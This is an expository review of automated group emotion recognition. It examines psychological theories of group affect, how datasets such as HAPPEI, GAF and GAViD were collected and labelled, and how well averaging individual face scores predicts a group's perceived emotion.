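# Automated emotion recognition for groups: why group emotion is not the sum of individual emotions

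## What a group's emotion is and what a system is asked to find

Automated emotion recognition for groups is a branch of affective computing, the field that builds software to detect human emotion. A system takes in a photograph, a video, a recorded conversation or a set of social media posts and assigns one emotion to the group as a whole. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Group-level Emotion Recognition* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first labelled picture collections to 2013 and names surveillance and collaborative learning as likely uses. *Automatic Emotion Recognition for Groups* (Veltmeijer, Gerritsen and Hindriks, 2023) says systems still need to handle groups that change size, subgroups that feel differently, and emotion that shifts over time.

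Many of these systems estimate each person's emotion first and then combine the estimates, so they depend heavily on how far a group's emotion can be computed from its members' emotions. Psychologists have argued for decades that a group's emotion is not simply the sum of those emotions. That argument contains several claims, some much better supported than others.

An exchange from an ordinary meeting shows what the software has to deal with. *New Frontiers in Analyzing Dynamic Group Interactions* (Lehmann-Willenbrock, Hung and Keyton, 2017) includes part of the transcript of an hour-long team meeting in which the members have been complaining about management and a troublesome machine. The exchange comes half an hour in and lasts under thirty seconds. One man remarks that he is always the fool. A colleague tells him to keep dreaming, and another laughs. Someone else then tells him that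 he has one opinion and the rest of them have another, and that this is the problem. The man giggles. The same speaker adds that it is good to hear his view, because something has to change.

A typical system would have to give one answer for the whole table, usually as a set of probabilities such as 0.55 for "positive", 0.30 for "neutral" and 0.15 for "negative" (these numbers are made up). Software that analyses faces would probably favour "positive" because of the laughter, while software that analyses only the words would probably favour "negative". Neither could distinguish whether the giggle was amusement or embarrassment.

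### Groups, emotions and labels

Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues hold that a group has at least three members. Much of what makes groups interesting, such as coalitions or a split into a majority and a minority, requires three people or more. Other definitions require only two. Huang and colleagues compare several definitions and conclude that people are a group when they share an objective and interact, directly or indirectly, over some period.

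Much of the training material fails that test. Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues (2025), who work on recorded discussions, complain in *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* that computer scientists took a theory about teams with a common purpose and applied it to people at concerts, silent protests and fights. In practice, researchers in this field often treat whoever is in the frame as a group.

Emotion is hard to define. Huang and colleagues cite a review that sorted 92 definitions, and they settle on a person's physiological and psychological responses to what happens around them. A camera records expression rather than these responses, and annotators, the people who label the training material, have little else to go on. Prabhu and colleagues told their annotators to rate only the emotion that members expressed, so a sarcastic remark in a cheerful tone counted as positive whatever the speaker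 meant. Member emotion therefore means the emotional state that an annotator or a program attributes to one person, and group emotion means the state they attribute to a group as a whole. Many researchers call group emotion "group affect" or "group-level emotion".

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how energetic it is. Excitement is high on both, gloom is low on both, anger is unpleasant but energetic, and relaxation is pleasant but calm. Prabhu and colleagues had annotators rate each 15-second segment of a discussion from 1 to 9 on both scales. Most systems instead label a group positive, neutral or negative. These labels divide valence into three and ignore arousal, so a furious crowd and a grieving one are both labelled negative. Huang and colleagues say the labels are this coarse partly because there are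 too few pictures of groups showing fear or contempt to train on.

### From picture to label

Given a photograph, a typical system first runs a detector that finds the faces and sometimes the bodies. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers that describe it, or directly into scores for positive, neutral and negative. The next step is aggregation, which is any rule that combines the members' readings into one reading of the group. The simplest rule is an average. A common refinement multiplies each member's reading by an attention weight, a learned number that sets how much that member counts. Many systems also run a separate network over the whole picture, and a final layer merges the two results and outputs the label. For video or sound, a system does this over short windows and may carry results from one window to the next.

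Researchers usually sort these systems by the evidence they use, as *Gems* (2025) does. Bottom-up systems rely on cues from individual members, such as faces, voices and postures. Top-down systems start from the scene, the event or the overall sound, and hybrid systems use both.

Four measures come up again and again. In the first three, the "true" answer is simply whatever the annotators decided.

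- Accuracy is the share of items that get the right label. Guessing among three equally common classes scores about 33%.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true values when the target is a number, so lower is better.
- Concordance correlation (CCC) runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely predictions follow the true values in both pattern and level. It equals twice the covariance of the two series, divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the truth but always sit two points too high have a perfect ordinary correlation and a lower CCC.
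- Agreement scores, usually a kappa or an alpha, show how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The versions are not interchangeable. For the same arousal ratings, Prabhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41 and an alpha of 0.82. Theirs is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the pooled ratings are and tends to rise as annotators join.

### Where "bottom-up" and "top-down" come from

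Computer scientists took both terms from organisational psychology, where they describe causes. *Work Teams Have Emotions, Too* (Barsade and Gibson, 2014) begins with the bottom-up view, in which members bring their passing moods and lasting tendencies to the group, and the team's mood is the average of theirs. Some companies' online tools poll each employee and average the answers. Evidence supports this approach, since average mood is correlated with team performance, and moods spread from person to person (emotional contagion), which tends to bring members closer to the average.

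Barsade and Gibson then argue that the group has an effect beyond the average of its members' emotions. People feel differently in groups, and often more strongly than they would alone, as in the enthusiasm of an all-staff sales meeting or the anger of a picket line. This is the top-down view, in which the group shapes its members' emotions. Kelly and Barsade (2001), in *Mood and emotions in small groups and work teams*, combine the two views. What members bring forms the group's affective composition, which operates together with an affective context, the group-level conditions that shape what members feel.

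It is easy to take the top-down view as an argument against averaging, and I think that is mostly a mistake.

If a picket line makes each worker twice as angry as they would be at home, nobody could predict the line's anger from how the workers feel at home. But a camera at the picket line records faces the group has already influenced, so an average of the readings from those faces includes that influence. The top-down view therefore rules out predicting a group's emotion from its members taken separately, but it is a much weaker objection to measuring the members while they are together.

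*Group Affect*, a 2015 review article by Barsade and Knight, names four components of group emotion, which bear more directly on averaging. In convergence, members' emotions become more alike, and when it is strong, almost any member's face represents the group as well as the average does. In divergence, they become less alike. Mishra, in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, quotes Barsade and Knight's definition of the resulting diversity as the pattern of emotion across members that they do not share. Averaging members' emotions removes this pattern.

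Emotional culture, the third component, covers the norms about which emotions members may show and how strongly. Barsade and Gibson mention that team members at Disneyland may not express negative emotions in the public areas of the parks. Because of this rule, software reading their faces would return "positive" all day, whatever they felt. The remaining component, dynamic process, is how the group's emotion at one moment affects what members feel at the next, which a single photograph cannot show.

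### Can an emotion be truly group-level?

Social psychologists have come at the subject from another side, by asking what people feel on behalf of a group. Smith, Seger and Mackie (2007), in *Can Emotions Be Truly Group Level?*, start from the idea that a group someone identifies with becomes part of that person's self. Events that touch the group then cause emotion even if they do nothing to the person, as when fans at home on the couch are elated by a win. They set four criteria for calling such emotions group-level:

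1. They differ from the same person's emotions as an individual.
2. They depend on how strongly the person identifies with the group.
3. Members of the group share them.
4. They help to regulate how members think of and act towards their own group and others.

Smith and colleagues tested these with two web questionnaires. In the first, 110 psychology students at Indiana University rated how much they felt each of 12 emotions, including pride, guilt and irritation, on a seven-point scale. They answered as individuals, as students of the university, and as Democrats or Republicans. The second, with 445 students, replaced the university with the United States and split anger into anger at one's own group and anger at outsiders.

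The two kinds of emotion overlapped only in part, as the average correlation between an emotion felt as an individual and the same emotion felt as a group member ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 across the groups. In the second study, students reported most emotions less strongly as members than as individuals, but they reported more pride, disgust and fear as Americans, and more anger at the other side as party supporters. People who identified more strongly with a group reported more positive emotion towards it (correlations averaged about 0.5) and slightly less negative emotion, but more anger at outsiders.

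To test sharing, Smith and colleagues predicted each student's rating of an emotion as a group member from two things: the student's rating of the same emotion as an individual, and the average rating that members of the group gave it. In simplified form:

member rating = constant + *b*₁ × individual rating + *b*₂ × group average

In the second study, *b*₁ was between 0.14 and 0.23 and *b*₂ between 0.76 and 0.89. With these weights, a student who rates personal irritation at 3, in a party whose members average 5, should report about 4.5 when answering as a Democrat.

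Part of that result is to be expected, because if nearly everyone rates pride above guilt, the average will predict each student's ratings well even if no student influenced another. Smith and colleagues ruled out one kind of circularity by computing the averages from a random third of the students and testing them on the rest, with almost identical results. Better evidence for sharing is that, in all three groups, the average predicted ratings more strongly for students who identified more with the group. But students who care little about a party may also tick low numbers for every emotion, which would produce a similar pattern.

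On the fourth criterion, emotions felt as a member predicted willingness to support the group, or to confront or avoid outsiders, in 24 of 48 tests across the two studies, compared with 8 of 48 for emotions felt as an individual. One could still object that asking people how they feel "as an American" invites a different answer from simply asking how they feel. Seger, Smith and Mackie (2008), in *Subtle activation of a social categorization triggers group-level emotions*, partly addressed this objection by bringing the membership to mind subtly instead of asking about it outright.

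The evidence that people have emotions as group members is fairly good, at least for American students and large social categories. It challenges averaging less than this report's title suggests. Every rating in these studies came from one person about that person's own feelings, and Smith and colleagues averaged the ratings to get the group's profile. The group-level emotion was therefore still an average, but of a different quantity from the one people report as individuals. That difference is a problem for a camera, because a sad face in a stadium looks much the same whether the person is sad about the match or about a divorce.

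The studies also did not show why members' emotions agree. Smith and colleagues suggest contagion, conformity to the group's norms, and similar reactions to the same events as possible reasons, but they did not design the studies to tell these apart.

### Three meanings of "not the sum"

Some people use the phrase to mean that the group has a separate state, different in kind from any member's. This meaning is the closest to the psychologists' concerns. Even if a group has such a state, it might still be possible to compute it exactly from the members' emotions. The temperature of a gas, for example, follows from the average energy of its molecules, although no single molecule has a temperature.

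The claim can also mean that averaging loses detail. Four people with a valence of 5 on the nine-point scale have the same average as two people at 9 and two at 1, though the second group is plainly in a different situation. This would be true even if a group's emotion were only the list of its members' emotions. The lost detail may also be recoverable from the members' own signals. Prabhu and colleagues first described groups by summarising each member's signals separately, using averages, spreads and extremes. They then added features for how pairs of members' signals moved together, and with sound and video combined the average CCC rose from 0.313 to 0.445. With sound alone, the pair features did worse than the simple summaries. Everything in the better model still came from individual people's faces and voices.

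In engineering, the claim that group emotion is not the sum of individual emotions means that a system predicts the group's label better when it also uses evidence other than the members. *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* (2025) treats understanding the scene as half of the essential task, alongside modelling the relations among people. But the scene can help just by making up for members whose faces are hidden. In a wedding photograph with half the guests facing away, the cake and the flowers are a decent clue to what those guests feel. A system that used them would beat one that read only the visible faces, even if every guest felt the same and the group's emotion were exactly the average of theirs.

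Evidence from the setting, such as a wedding cake, can also help because the annotators saw it too. If they labelled a picture positive because it showed a wedding, software that recognises weddings will match their label whatever the guests were feeling.

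## Where the data come from and who decides the label

Annotators may label a picture positive because it shows a wedding, so it matters which pictures they saw and what the researchers asked them. Researchers build most group emotion datasets in much the same way. They enter search terms on a photo or video site, discard unsuitable results, have several people label the rest, and take the majority answer as the truth.

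### From a search term to a labelled picture

The first dataset of this kind was HAPPEI, short for Happy People Images, which Abhinav Dhall and colleagues collected from the photo site Flickr. The search terms included "convocation", "marriage" and "party" (Dhall, Goecke and colleagues, 2016, *EmotiW 2016*). A face detector picked out the pictures with several faces. Human labellers then rated each group's happiness from 0 to 5 (neutral, small smile, large smile, small laugh, large laugh and thrilled). They also rated every face on the same scale and noted how much of it was hidden and whether it pointed at the camera. Because HAPPEI has a label for each member as well as for the group, it is well suited to testing rules for combining individual ratings into a group rating.

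HAPPEI contains only happy or neutral groups, so Dhall's team built the Group Affect Database (GAF), which uses the three-class label. *The more the merrier* (Dhall, Joshi and colleagues, 2015) introduced GAF along with a survey of what shapes viewers' impressions of a group. The database began with 504 images and grew for EmotiW, a yearly contest in recognising emotion under uncontrolled conditions. For version 2.0, Dhall, Goecke and colleagues searched Google Images and Flickr for happy and sad events, including festivals, parties, silent protests and violence (*From Individual to Group-Level Emotion Recognition*, 2017). The search terms for version 3.0 included world cup winners, laughing clubs, siblings and riots (*Predicting Group Cohesiveness in Images*, 2018).

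Two other picture datasets also record arousal. MultiEmoVA, described by its creator Mou (2020) in *Affect Analysis and Membership Recognition in Group Settings*, has only 250 images. Fifteen annotators rated each image at one of three levels of valence and one of three levels of arousal. In *FindingEmo*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2024) paid workers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to rate 25,000 images for valence, arousal and type of emotion. The workers judged each image as a whole instead of face by face.

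The table compares these datasets with the main video collections. Most of the figures come from overviews by Huang and colleagues, by Mou, and by Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GAViD*. A dash marks a figure missing from all three overviews.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Group label | Group size | Annotators and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPEI | Flickr, social events | 4,886 images collected, 3,134 used in the 2016 contest | Happiness, 0 to 5 | About 4 faces on average | 4 annotators |
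| MultiEmoVA | Flickr and Google Images | 250 images | Valence and arousal, 3 levels each | Varies | 15 per image |
| GAF 2.0 | Flickr and Google Images, happy and sad events | 6,471 images | Three-class | – | 2 or 3 experts |
| GAF 3.0 | Web search, social events | 17,172 images | Three-class | – | 5 annotators |
| GroupEmoW | Web search | 15,894 images | Three-class | 2 to 9 people | – |
| SiteGroEmo | Tourist scenes worldwide | 10,034 images | Three-class | – | – |
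| FindingEmo | Images of social settings | 25,000 images | Valence, arousal, 8 emotions | Several people | Prolific workers |
| VGAF | YouTube | 4,183 clips | Three-class, plus cohesion | Varies | – |
| GECV | Leisure and crowd scenes | 627 videos | Three-class | Includes crowds | – |
| GCE | YouTube interviews, meetings and informal talk | 1,029 clips | Three-class | – | – |
| GAViD | YouTube | 5,091 clips of 5 seconds | Three-class, plus 5 emotions | 2 or more people | 3 per clip; kappa 0.72 for valence, 0.65 for emotions |

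The last column, on agreement between annotators, has the least information, which is unfortunate because agreement shows how well defined the task is. *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* (2016) mentions that the four labellers of HAPPEI's faces annotated different images. Each face therefore has only one person's rating, so agreement on the face ratings can't be computed.

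Published sizes for HAPPEI range from 2,000 to 4,886 images, mostly because people count different things. Dhall's team collected 4,886 images, and the 2016 contest used 3,134 of them, with 1,500 for training, 1,138 for validation (tuning a system before the final test) and 496 for testing. Huang and colleagues give 2,638, which is training plus validation. *Riesz-based Volume Local Binary Pattern and A Novel Group Expression Model* (Huang, Dhall and colleagues, 2015) used only 2,000 in its experiments. Two other figures look like errors. *Feature Extraction via Recurrent Random Deep Ensembles* (2017) gives 2,836 for training plus validation, which is 2,638 with two digits swapped, and *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* gives 2,886 for the whole set, one digit away from 4,886. Two papers that report results on HAPPEI may therefore have used quite different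 sets of images.

The HAPPEI labels also bunch in the middle. Of the 2,638 training and validation images, 1,256 have the label "small laugh" (3) and only 38 have "thrilled" (5). A program that answered 3 every time would have a mean absolute error of about 0.66 on these images, so a system's error of 0.5 or 0.6 is a smaller improvement than it may seem. One remedy is to discard data so that every level has the same number of examples. *Feature Extraction via Recurrent Random Deep Ensembles* describes training on 380 faces from each of the six levels, because only 380 faces had the top label, which left 2,280 faces out of 10,400.

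### How GAViD got its labels

GAViD (Group Affect from Videos) is the newest dataset in the table, and Kumar and colleagues describe its construction in enough detail to follow each step.

The researchers searched YouTube by keyword and kept only videos that had a Creative Commons licence and showed at least two people, which left 321. They cut these into five-second clips, reasoning that an expression typically lasts four or five seconds, and kept at most 35 clips per video, for a total of 5,130. They then manually removed clips with no recognisable group, no clearly detectable faces, low resolution, or hardly any change between frames. This removed only 39 clips, leaving 5,091.

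The 5,091 clips come from only 321 videos, an average of about 16 clips per video, so many of them show the same people and places. Kumar and colleagues put all the clips from each video in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a system could have scored well by recognising a room it had already seen in training.

Kumar and colleagues recruited 108 annotators with an average age of 28. Three of them watched each clip, chose its valence, emotion, intensity and type of interaction (cooperative, hostile or neutral), and noted actions such as clapping or shouting. Two matching votes settled the label. If all three annotators disagreed, a fourth person voted, and if there was still no consensus, the researchers discarded the clip.

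The discard rule can never apply to valence, because it requires four viewers to choose four different labels and there are only three: positive, neutral and negative. If the first three viewers all disagree, the fourth has to agree with one of them and so decides the label alone. The clips that viewers found hardest to read therefore stay in the dataset. Four viewers could all disagree on the discrete emotions, which have more options, but the rule seems to have removed no clips there either, since the number of clips is 5,091 both before and after annotation.

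The kappa for valence was 0.72, calculated as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the final dataset, 51% of clips are positive, 26% neutral and 23% negative. Two people picking labels at random in those proportions would agree 38% of the time, so a kappa of 0.72 means that two annotators agreed on about 83% of clips. That is respectable for such a loose judgement, but with three viewers per clip, it implies that the vote was split on roughly one clip in four. The label does not show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. For discrete emotions the kappa was 0.65, or agreement on about 77% of clips by the same calculation.

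The discrete emotion labels are broad. Kumar and colleagues counted "excitement" and "peaceful" as happy and "frustrated" as angry, so a leaping crowd and a quiet picnic get the same label. There are 2,428 happy clips, 1,522 neutral, 884 angry, 201 sad and 56 fearful. The emotion and valence labels are also not fully consistent, as at least 220 clips have a neutral emotion but a positive or negative valence.

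GAViD also includes a written description of the event, setting and interaction in each clip. Video-ChatGPT, a language model that accepts video, generated the descriptions, and the annotators checked them. One is of a girl in a white dress singing while people dance around her, and another is of a boss scolding his employee in an office. Kumar and colleagues feed these texts to their recognition system along with the video and audio.

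The people who checked the descriptions also chose the emotion labels, and "scolding" is already a judgement about emotion. If they read the text before they voted, it may have pushed them towards "negative". A system that reads the same text would then match their label partly because the same sentence had influenced both. Having a second set of annotators label some of the clips without the descriptions would show how large the effect is.

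### The impression of an outsider

In all eleven datasets, the label is how strangers judged the group's emotion by looking at it. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt, which would have been impossible for the photographs from Flickr. The researchers who build the datasets are mostly open about this. Dhall and colleagues defined the 2016 contest task as inferring how people perceive the group's overall emotion, and the 2017 task was to classify a group's "perceived mood".

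Dhall, Goecke and Gedeon, in *Automatic Group Happiness Intensity Analysis*, ran a user study of what affects people's impressions of a group's happiness. The attributes they identified include the members' expressions, the background and how the group is arranged, but also the members' age, gender and attractiveness. If viewers rate a group as happier because its members are better looking, that bias goes into the labels, and a system scores better by copying it.

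Dhall and colleagues also note that, in this line of work, the perceived mood of a group turned out not to be an averaging problem. This is evidence about how viewers judge groups, although people often cite it as evidence that group emotion is not the sum of its members' emotions. A viewer who pays more attention to the large face at the front of a photograph than to the small one at the back will form an impression that differs from a plain average, even if the group has no emotion beyond those of its members.

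How much this matters depends on the use. Dhall, Goecke and Gedeon used their method to pick the best shot and create photo albums, where a viewer's impression is what the user wants. A teacher checking whether students are frustrated, or a manager checking how a team is doing, needs to know what the members feel, and these labels give little information about that.

Mou, who helped to annotate part of the AMIGOS dataset, describes 16 people watching film excerpts in four groups of four and another 17 watching alone. The excerpts lasted 14 to 24 minutes and ranged from a horror film to Mr Bean. Participants rated their own valence, arousal and basic emotions. Three researchers also rated each participant from the video, giving one number for every 20 seconds, with the sound off so that they judged only visible behaviour.

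The three outside raters reached an alpha of 0.80 for arousal and 0.89 for valence when rating the groups. They largely agreed on how people looked, but they could still have been wrong about what people felt. All three could mistake an embarrassed giggle for amusement, for example. Checking for such errors requires comparing their ratings with what the participants reported.

A direct test of how a group's emotion relates to its members' feelings would need a group label and members' self-reports from the same occasion. None of the datasets in the table has both. Even AMIGOS has no label for the group as a whole, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and the web datasets have group labels but no self-reports.

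*Predicting Group Cohesiveness in Images* reports that five people aged between 21 and 30, three women and two men, labelled GAF 3.0. Huang and colleagues instead describe the annotators of the GAF series as two or three experts in affective computing. In either account, at most five people decided the emotion of more than 17,000 groups.

Huang and colleagues warn that annotators from different cultures may label the same picture differently, but they cite no measurement of the effect. The warning is plausible, since people learn when to smile and how much, and a row of straight faces in a formal portrait means different things to different viewers. GAViD's published statistics cover the annotators' age and gender and the ethnicity of the people on screen, but not where the annotators come from. A simple experiment would be to have annotators in two countries label the same clips, then compare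 agreement within each country with agreement between them. If the two were about equal, culture would be a minor concern.

### What the search terms and filters do to the task

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the pictures found by searching for "birthday party" are labelled positive and 90% of those found by searching for "riot" are labelled negative. A program that could recognise only balloons and burning cars would label 90% of the pictures correctly without using any information about the people in them. Annotators are free to call a riot cheerful, but if they rarely do, the search term has largely determined the label in advance.

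The class sizes suggest how much the searches affect the mix of emotions. GAF 3.0 is well balanced, with 6,553 positive images, 5,364 neutral and 5,256 negative. Huang and colleagues note that nearly all the datasets they list are similarly balanced. The exception is SiteGroEmo, the collection of tourist scenes, in which only 1,019 of 10,034 images are negative. Most pictures that people put online are probably cheerful too, so researchers who want as many unhappy groups as happy ones have to search for them, most obviously in pictures of protests, fights and disasters. As a result, the data contain plenty of angry crowds and presumably few unhappy birthday parties. Pictures of such parties would show whether a system is responding to the people or the event.

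MultiEmoVA began with 400 images, but 150 were removed by hand because the emotional expression was ambiguous. Some of these probably showed a group who all had the same unreadable expression. Others must have shown some people laughing and some looking upset, since a group like that has no single obvious label. An average is also least informative for mixed groups, so a dataset without them makes averaging individual emotions look better than it is.

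The labels also hide mixed groups. Huang and colleagues suggest that datasets label only valence partly because members' expressions differ so much that annotators would struggle to agree on anything more specific. When viewers can choose only positive, neutral or negative, a half-happy, half-angry group may well be labelled "neutral", just like a group of people waiting for a bus. Publishing the individual votes alongside the majority label would be an easy improvement, since it would distinguish a picture with five votes for positive and five for negative from one with ten votes for neutral.

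Keyword searches make the scene more informative than it would be in a random sample of gatherings, and removing ambiguous pictures makes the members of each group more alike. Both steps complicate comparisons between bottom-up cues, such as faces, and top-down cues, such as the scene. The search terms may explain part of the lead when a system that uses the scene beats an average of the faces, and the removal of ambiguous pictures may partly explain cases where the average does almost as well.

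The requirement for visible faces further narrows the range of images. Software checked for faces in HAPPEI and MultiEmoVA, and people did so in GAViD. GroupEmoW includes only pictures of two to nine people engaged in some activity. The 2,000 HAPPEI images that Huang, Dhall and colleagues used contain 7,490 faces, an average of fewer than four per picture. A march filmed from behind, or a stadium crowd in which each face is a few pixels wide, would rarely pass these filters.

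In most of this research, a "group" is a handful of people whose faces the camera can see, and in photographs they are often posing. Posed smiles are easy to detect but are weak evidence of how anyone feels. Among the datasets in the table, GECV includes crowded scenes but has only 627 videos. Kumar and colleagues list several collections of crowd footage made for other purposes, including Violent Flows, with 246 videos, and note that these are labelled for behaviour such as fighting or panic, not emotion.

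## Adding up faces: what an average captures and what it loses

A few people facing a camera, the usual content of these datasets, are the easiest case for the simplest method, which scores each face and averages the scores. Dhall and Goecke (2012), in *Group Expression Intensity Estimation in Videos via Gaussian Processes*, built an early version to find the happiest moment in a film clip. For every frame, their software works through five steps:

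1. A face detector finds the faces.
2. A second program locates landmark points on each face, which the software uses to line up and crop all the faces in the same way.
3. The software turns each cropped face into a list of numbers describing its edges and texture.
4. A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, converts the list into a smile intensity from 0 (neutral) to 5 (thrilled).
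5. The software adds up the intensities and divides by the number of faces.

For *m* faces with intensities *I*₁ to *I*ₘ, the last step is

group happiness = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₘ) / *m*

The regression model learned from 3,400 Flickr faces that people had labelled by hand. Its predictions were off by 0.72 points on average, while the three other kinds of regression that Dhall and Goecke tried were off by 0.96 to 1.11. An error of 0.72 is large on a scale from 0 to 5, but averaging over several faces reduces it. If the model's mistakes on different faces are unrelated, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of faces, so averaging four faces halves it. The real gain will be smaller, because dim light or a blurred lens affects the model's estimates for every face in the picture.

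### Should a big face count for more?

Dhall and Goecke's other formula gives more weight to people near the camera. It weights each face by the distance between its eyes, divided by the average of that distance in the frame. Suppose one person's eyes are 60 pixels apart and another's are 20. The average is 40, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If the near person scores 4 and the far one 0, the plain average is 2 and the weighted average is 3. The full formula also adjusts for each face's distance from the centre of the image.

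Ten people then rated film summaries made with each formula and preferred those made with the weighted one. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the paper gives no average ratings, so the strength of the preference is unclear.

*Finding Happiest Moments in a Social Context* (Dhall and colleagues, 2013) added a program that estimates how much of each face is hidden. Dhall's thesis, *Facial expression recognition in the wild*, sets out three models of group happiness: the plain average, the weighted average, and a "topic model" borrowed from text analysis. The topic model treats a picture somewhat like a document. It sorts the details of the faces into a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns and counts the patterns, with higher counts for people with more weight. It then learns which mixtures of patterns go with which level of happiness.

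The weights depend much more on size than on position. Huang, Dhall and colleagues (2018), in *A Global Alignment Kernel based Approach for Group-level Happiness Intensity Estimation*, give a later version of the formula:

weight = |1 − 0.1 × *d*| × *s*

Here *s* is the face's size relative to its neighbours, and *d* is its distance from the centre of the group, relative to the average distance. A face at the average distance gets 0.9 of the weight its size alone would give it, and a face twice as far out gets 0.8, about 11% less. Doubling the size of a face doubles its weight.

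Huang and colleagues compared Dhall's three models on HAPPEI in 2015 and added a fourth, which makes the estimate for each face depend partly on the faces next to it. *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* reprints the errors:

| Rule for combining the faces | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | about 0.66 |
| Plain average | 0.562 |
| Average weighted by size and position | 0.547 |
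| Topic model | 0.541 |
| Adjust each face for its neighbours, then take the plain average | 0.529 |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because it covers the 2,638 training and validation images, while the others come from four rounds of training on 1,500 images and testing on 500.

Weighting the faces reduced the error by less than 3%. The best of the four models still takes an ordinary average, and its advantage comes from changing the scores before averaging them. Dhall's team is strictly right that perceived group mood is not an averaging problem, since all three alternatives beat the plain average, but on HAPPEI they beat it only slightly.

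*Feature Extraction via Recurrent Random Deep Ensembles* reports a cleaner test, because it changes the combining rule and the quality of the face reader separately. It measures root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily. Always answering 3 would give an error of about 1.0 on HAPPEI's training and validation images. With one neural network reading the faces, the plain average of the face scores had an error of 0.596 on the validation images. With five networks, the error fell to 0.563. Weighting the faces lowered it only slightly further, to 0.556.

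The weights reduced the error in all twelve comparisons in that paper, by between 0.001 and 0.009, so the effect is probably real. Better face reading reduced it by more than four times as much. Averaging the networks' descriptions of the faces and then scoring the result also did slightly better than averaging the scores, with errors of 0.554 unweighted and 0.548 weighted. A single happiness score per face discards some information that the descriptions contain.

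The weights may help for two reasons. Annotators may pay more attention to large faces, so that the label depends more on the people in front. Software may also read large faces more accurately because they have more pixels. In that case, giving those faces more weight produces a better estimate of the plain average, so weights would help even if every member counted equally toward the label.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting HAPPEI's human scores for individual faces into both formulas and seeing which result is closer to the human group score. If the weighted result were still closer, the annotators would have to be favouring the large faces. If it were no longer closer, the weights would mostly have been compensating for errors in reading individual faces.

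### A harder test on mixed emotions

The average looks much worse on GAF 2.0, which includes protests and funerals as well as parties. In *Group Affect Prediction Using Multimodal Distributions*, Shamsi, Singh and Wadhwa (2017) used an existing program to score every face for seven emotions. They averaged each emotion's scores over the faces and took the emotion with the highest average, counting anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise as negative. This was right on 42.4% of the validation images, compared with 37.4% for always answering "positive".

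Shamsi and colleagues conclude that averaging is unreliable, but their other results suggest that the average was only part of the problem. They gave the same seven averages to a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, and it reached 48.1% accuracy. The forest had no extra information about the group, but it learned a better way to turn the averages into a label than picking the highest one. In their scheme, picking the highest let a roomful of surprised faces count as negative. The forest was also right on 99.1% of its training images, which suggests that it had largely memorised them, so a classifier less prone to memorising might have done better with the same averages.

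Their best method kept the size and position of the faces. It drew each face as a coloured blob on a blank picture, using red for negative, green for neutral and blue for positive, with larger blobs for larger faces. An image-recognition network then classified the picture with 55.2% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for the contest's baseline. The network's input did not include the scene, so all the extra accuracy came from the faces and where they were.

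It is hard to tell how much came from size and how much from position. Shamsi and colleagues also made blobs fainter the farther they were from the centre of the picture. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 54.7% with a small network and fell from 55.2% to 52.2% with a larger one.

### Groups that an average cannot tell apart

Averaging loses some information for purely arithmetic reasons. In the table, each member has a valence between −1 and +1, and the spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far members typically are from the mean.

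| Group | Sum | Mean | Spread | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at +1, two at −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Four at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three at +1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Thirty at +0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Nine at +0.5, one at −1 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Ten at +0.35 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

If a delighted face scores 1 and a barely pleased face scores 0.1, three delighted people and thirty barely pleased people have the same sum. Their means differ, but the mean is 1 for three delighted people and also for three hundred. Reporting the mean with the group size keeps the information in both measures, because multiplying the two gives the sum.

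The first two groups have the same mean but different spreads. The last two groups also differ in spread, and the minimum shows that this is because one of them has nine fairly cheerful people and one very unhappy person. A teacher with a class of ten would want to know about that one student, but couldn't tell from a mean of 0.35.

The minimum and maximum also have a weakness, because each depends on a single face. Suppose the software wrongly reads one face in twenty as very unhappy (an invented figure). A group of four would contain at least one such mistake 19% of the time, and a group of thirty 79% of the time. In a large group, the minimum would mostly reflect the software's errors. One wrong face in thirty barely changes the mean, which is a good reason to keep the mean even alongside other numbers.

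Even together, these numbers don't show who feels what. The two happy people in the split group could be a couple who have quarrelled with the unhappy couple, or each couple could contain one happy and one unhappy person. Every column in the table would be the same in both cases.

*Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework* provides evidence that the extra numbers help. One method in the paper describes the small patches of all the faces in a picture by their average appearance and how much it varies. Using faces alone, this method had an error of 0.519 on HAPPEI, about 8% below the plain average's 0.562. But the variation is in how the faces look, which is only loosely related to variation in what people feel. Keeping more detail also doesn't always help. A method that only counted how often each type of patch occurred had an error of 0.702, worse than always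 answering 3.

Most of the evidence for averaging comes from HAPPEI, a dataset with no unhappy people in it. HAPPEI therefore can't be used to measure how badly an average does with a divided group, the case where averaging should fail worst.

### What viewers say they notice

The labels record viewers' impressions, so how people form those impressions matters as much as the arithmetic. According to *Analyzing the Affect of a Group of People Using Multi-modal Framework*, the influences that Dhall and colleagues found in their survey for *The more the merrier* include a pleasant scene and the members' clothes. Shamsi and colleagues cite Dhall's team on the role of large smiling faces. In an earlier study of group happiness, Dhall and colleagues also list how much of each face is hidden.

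A weighted average of the emotions read from faces can easily account for each face's size and visibility, but no weighting can include clothes or scenery, because they are not readings of anyone's emotion.

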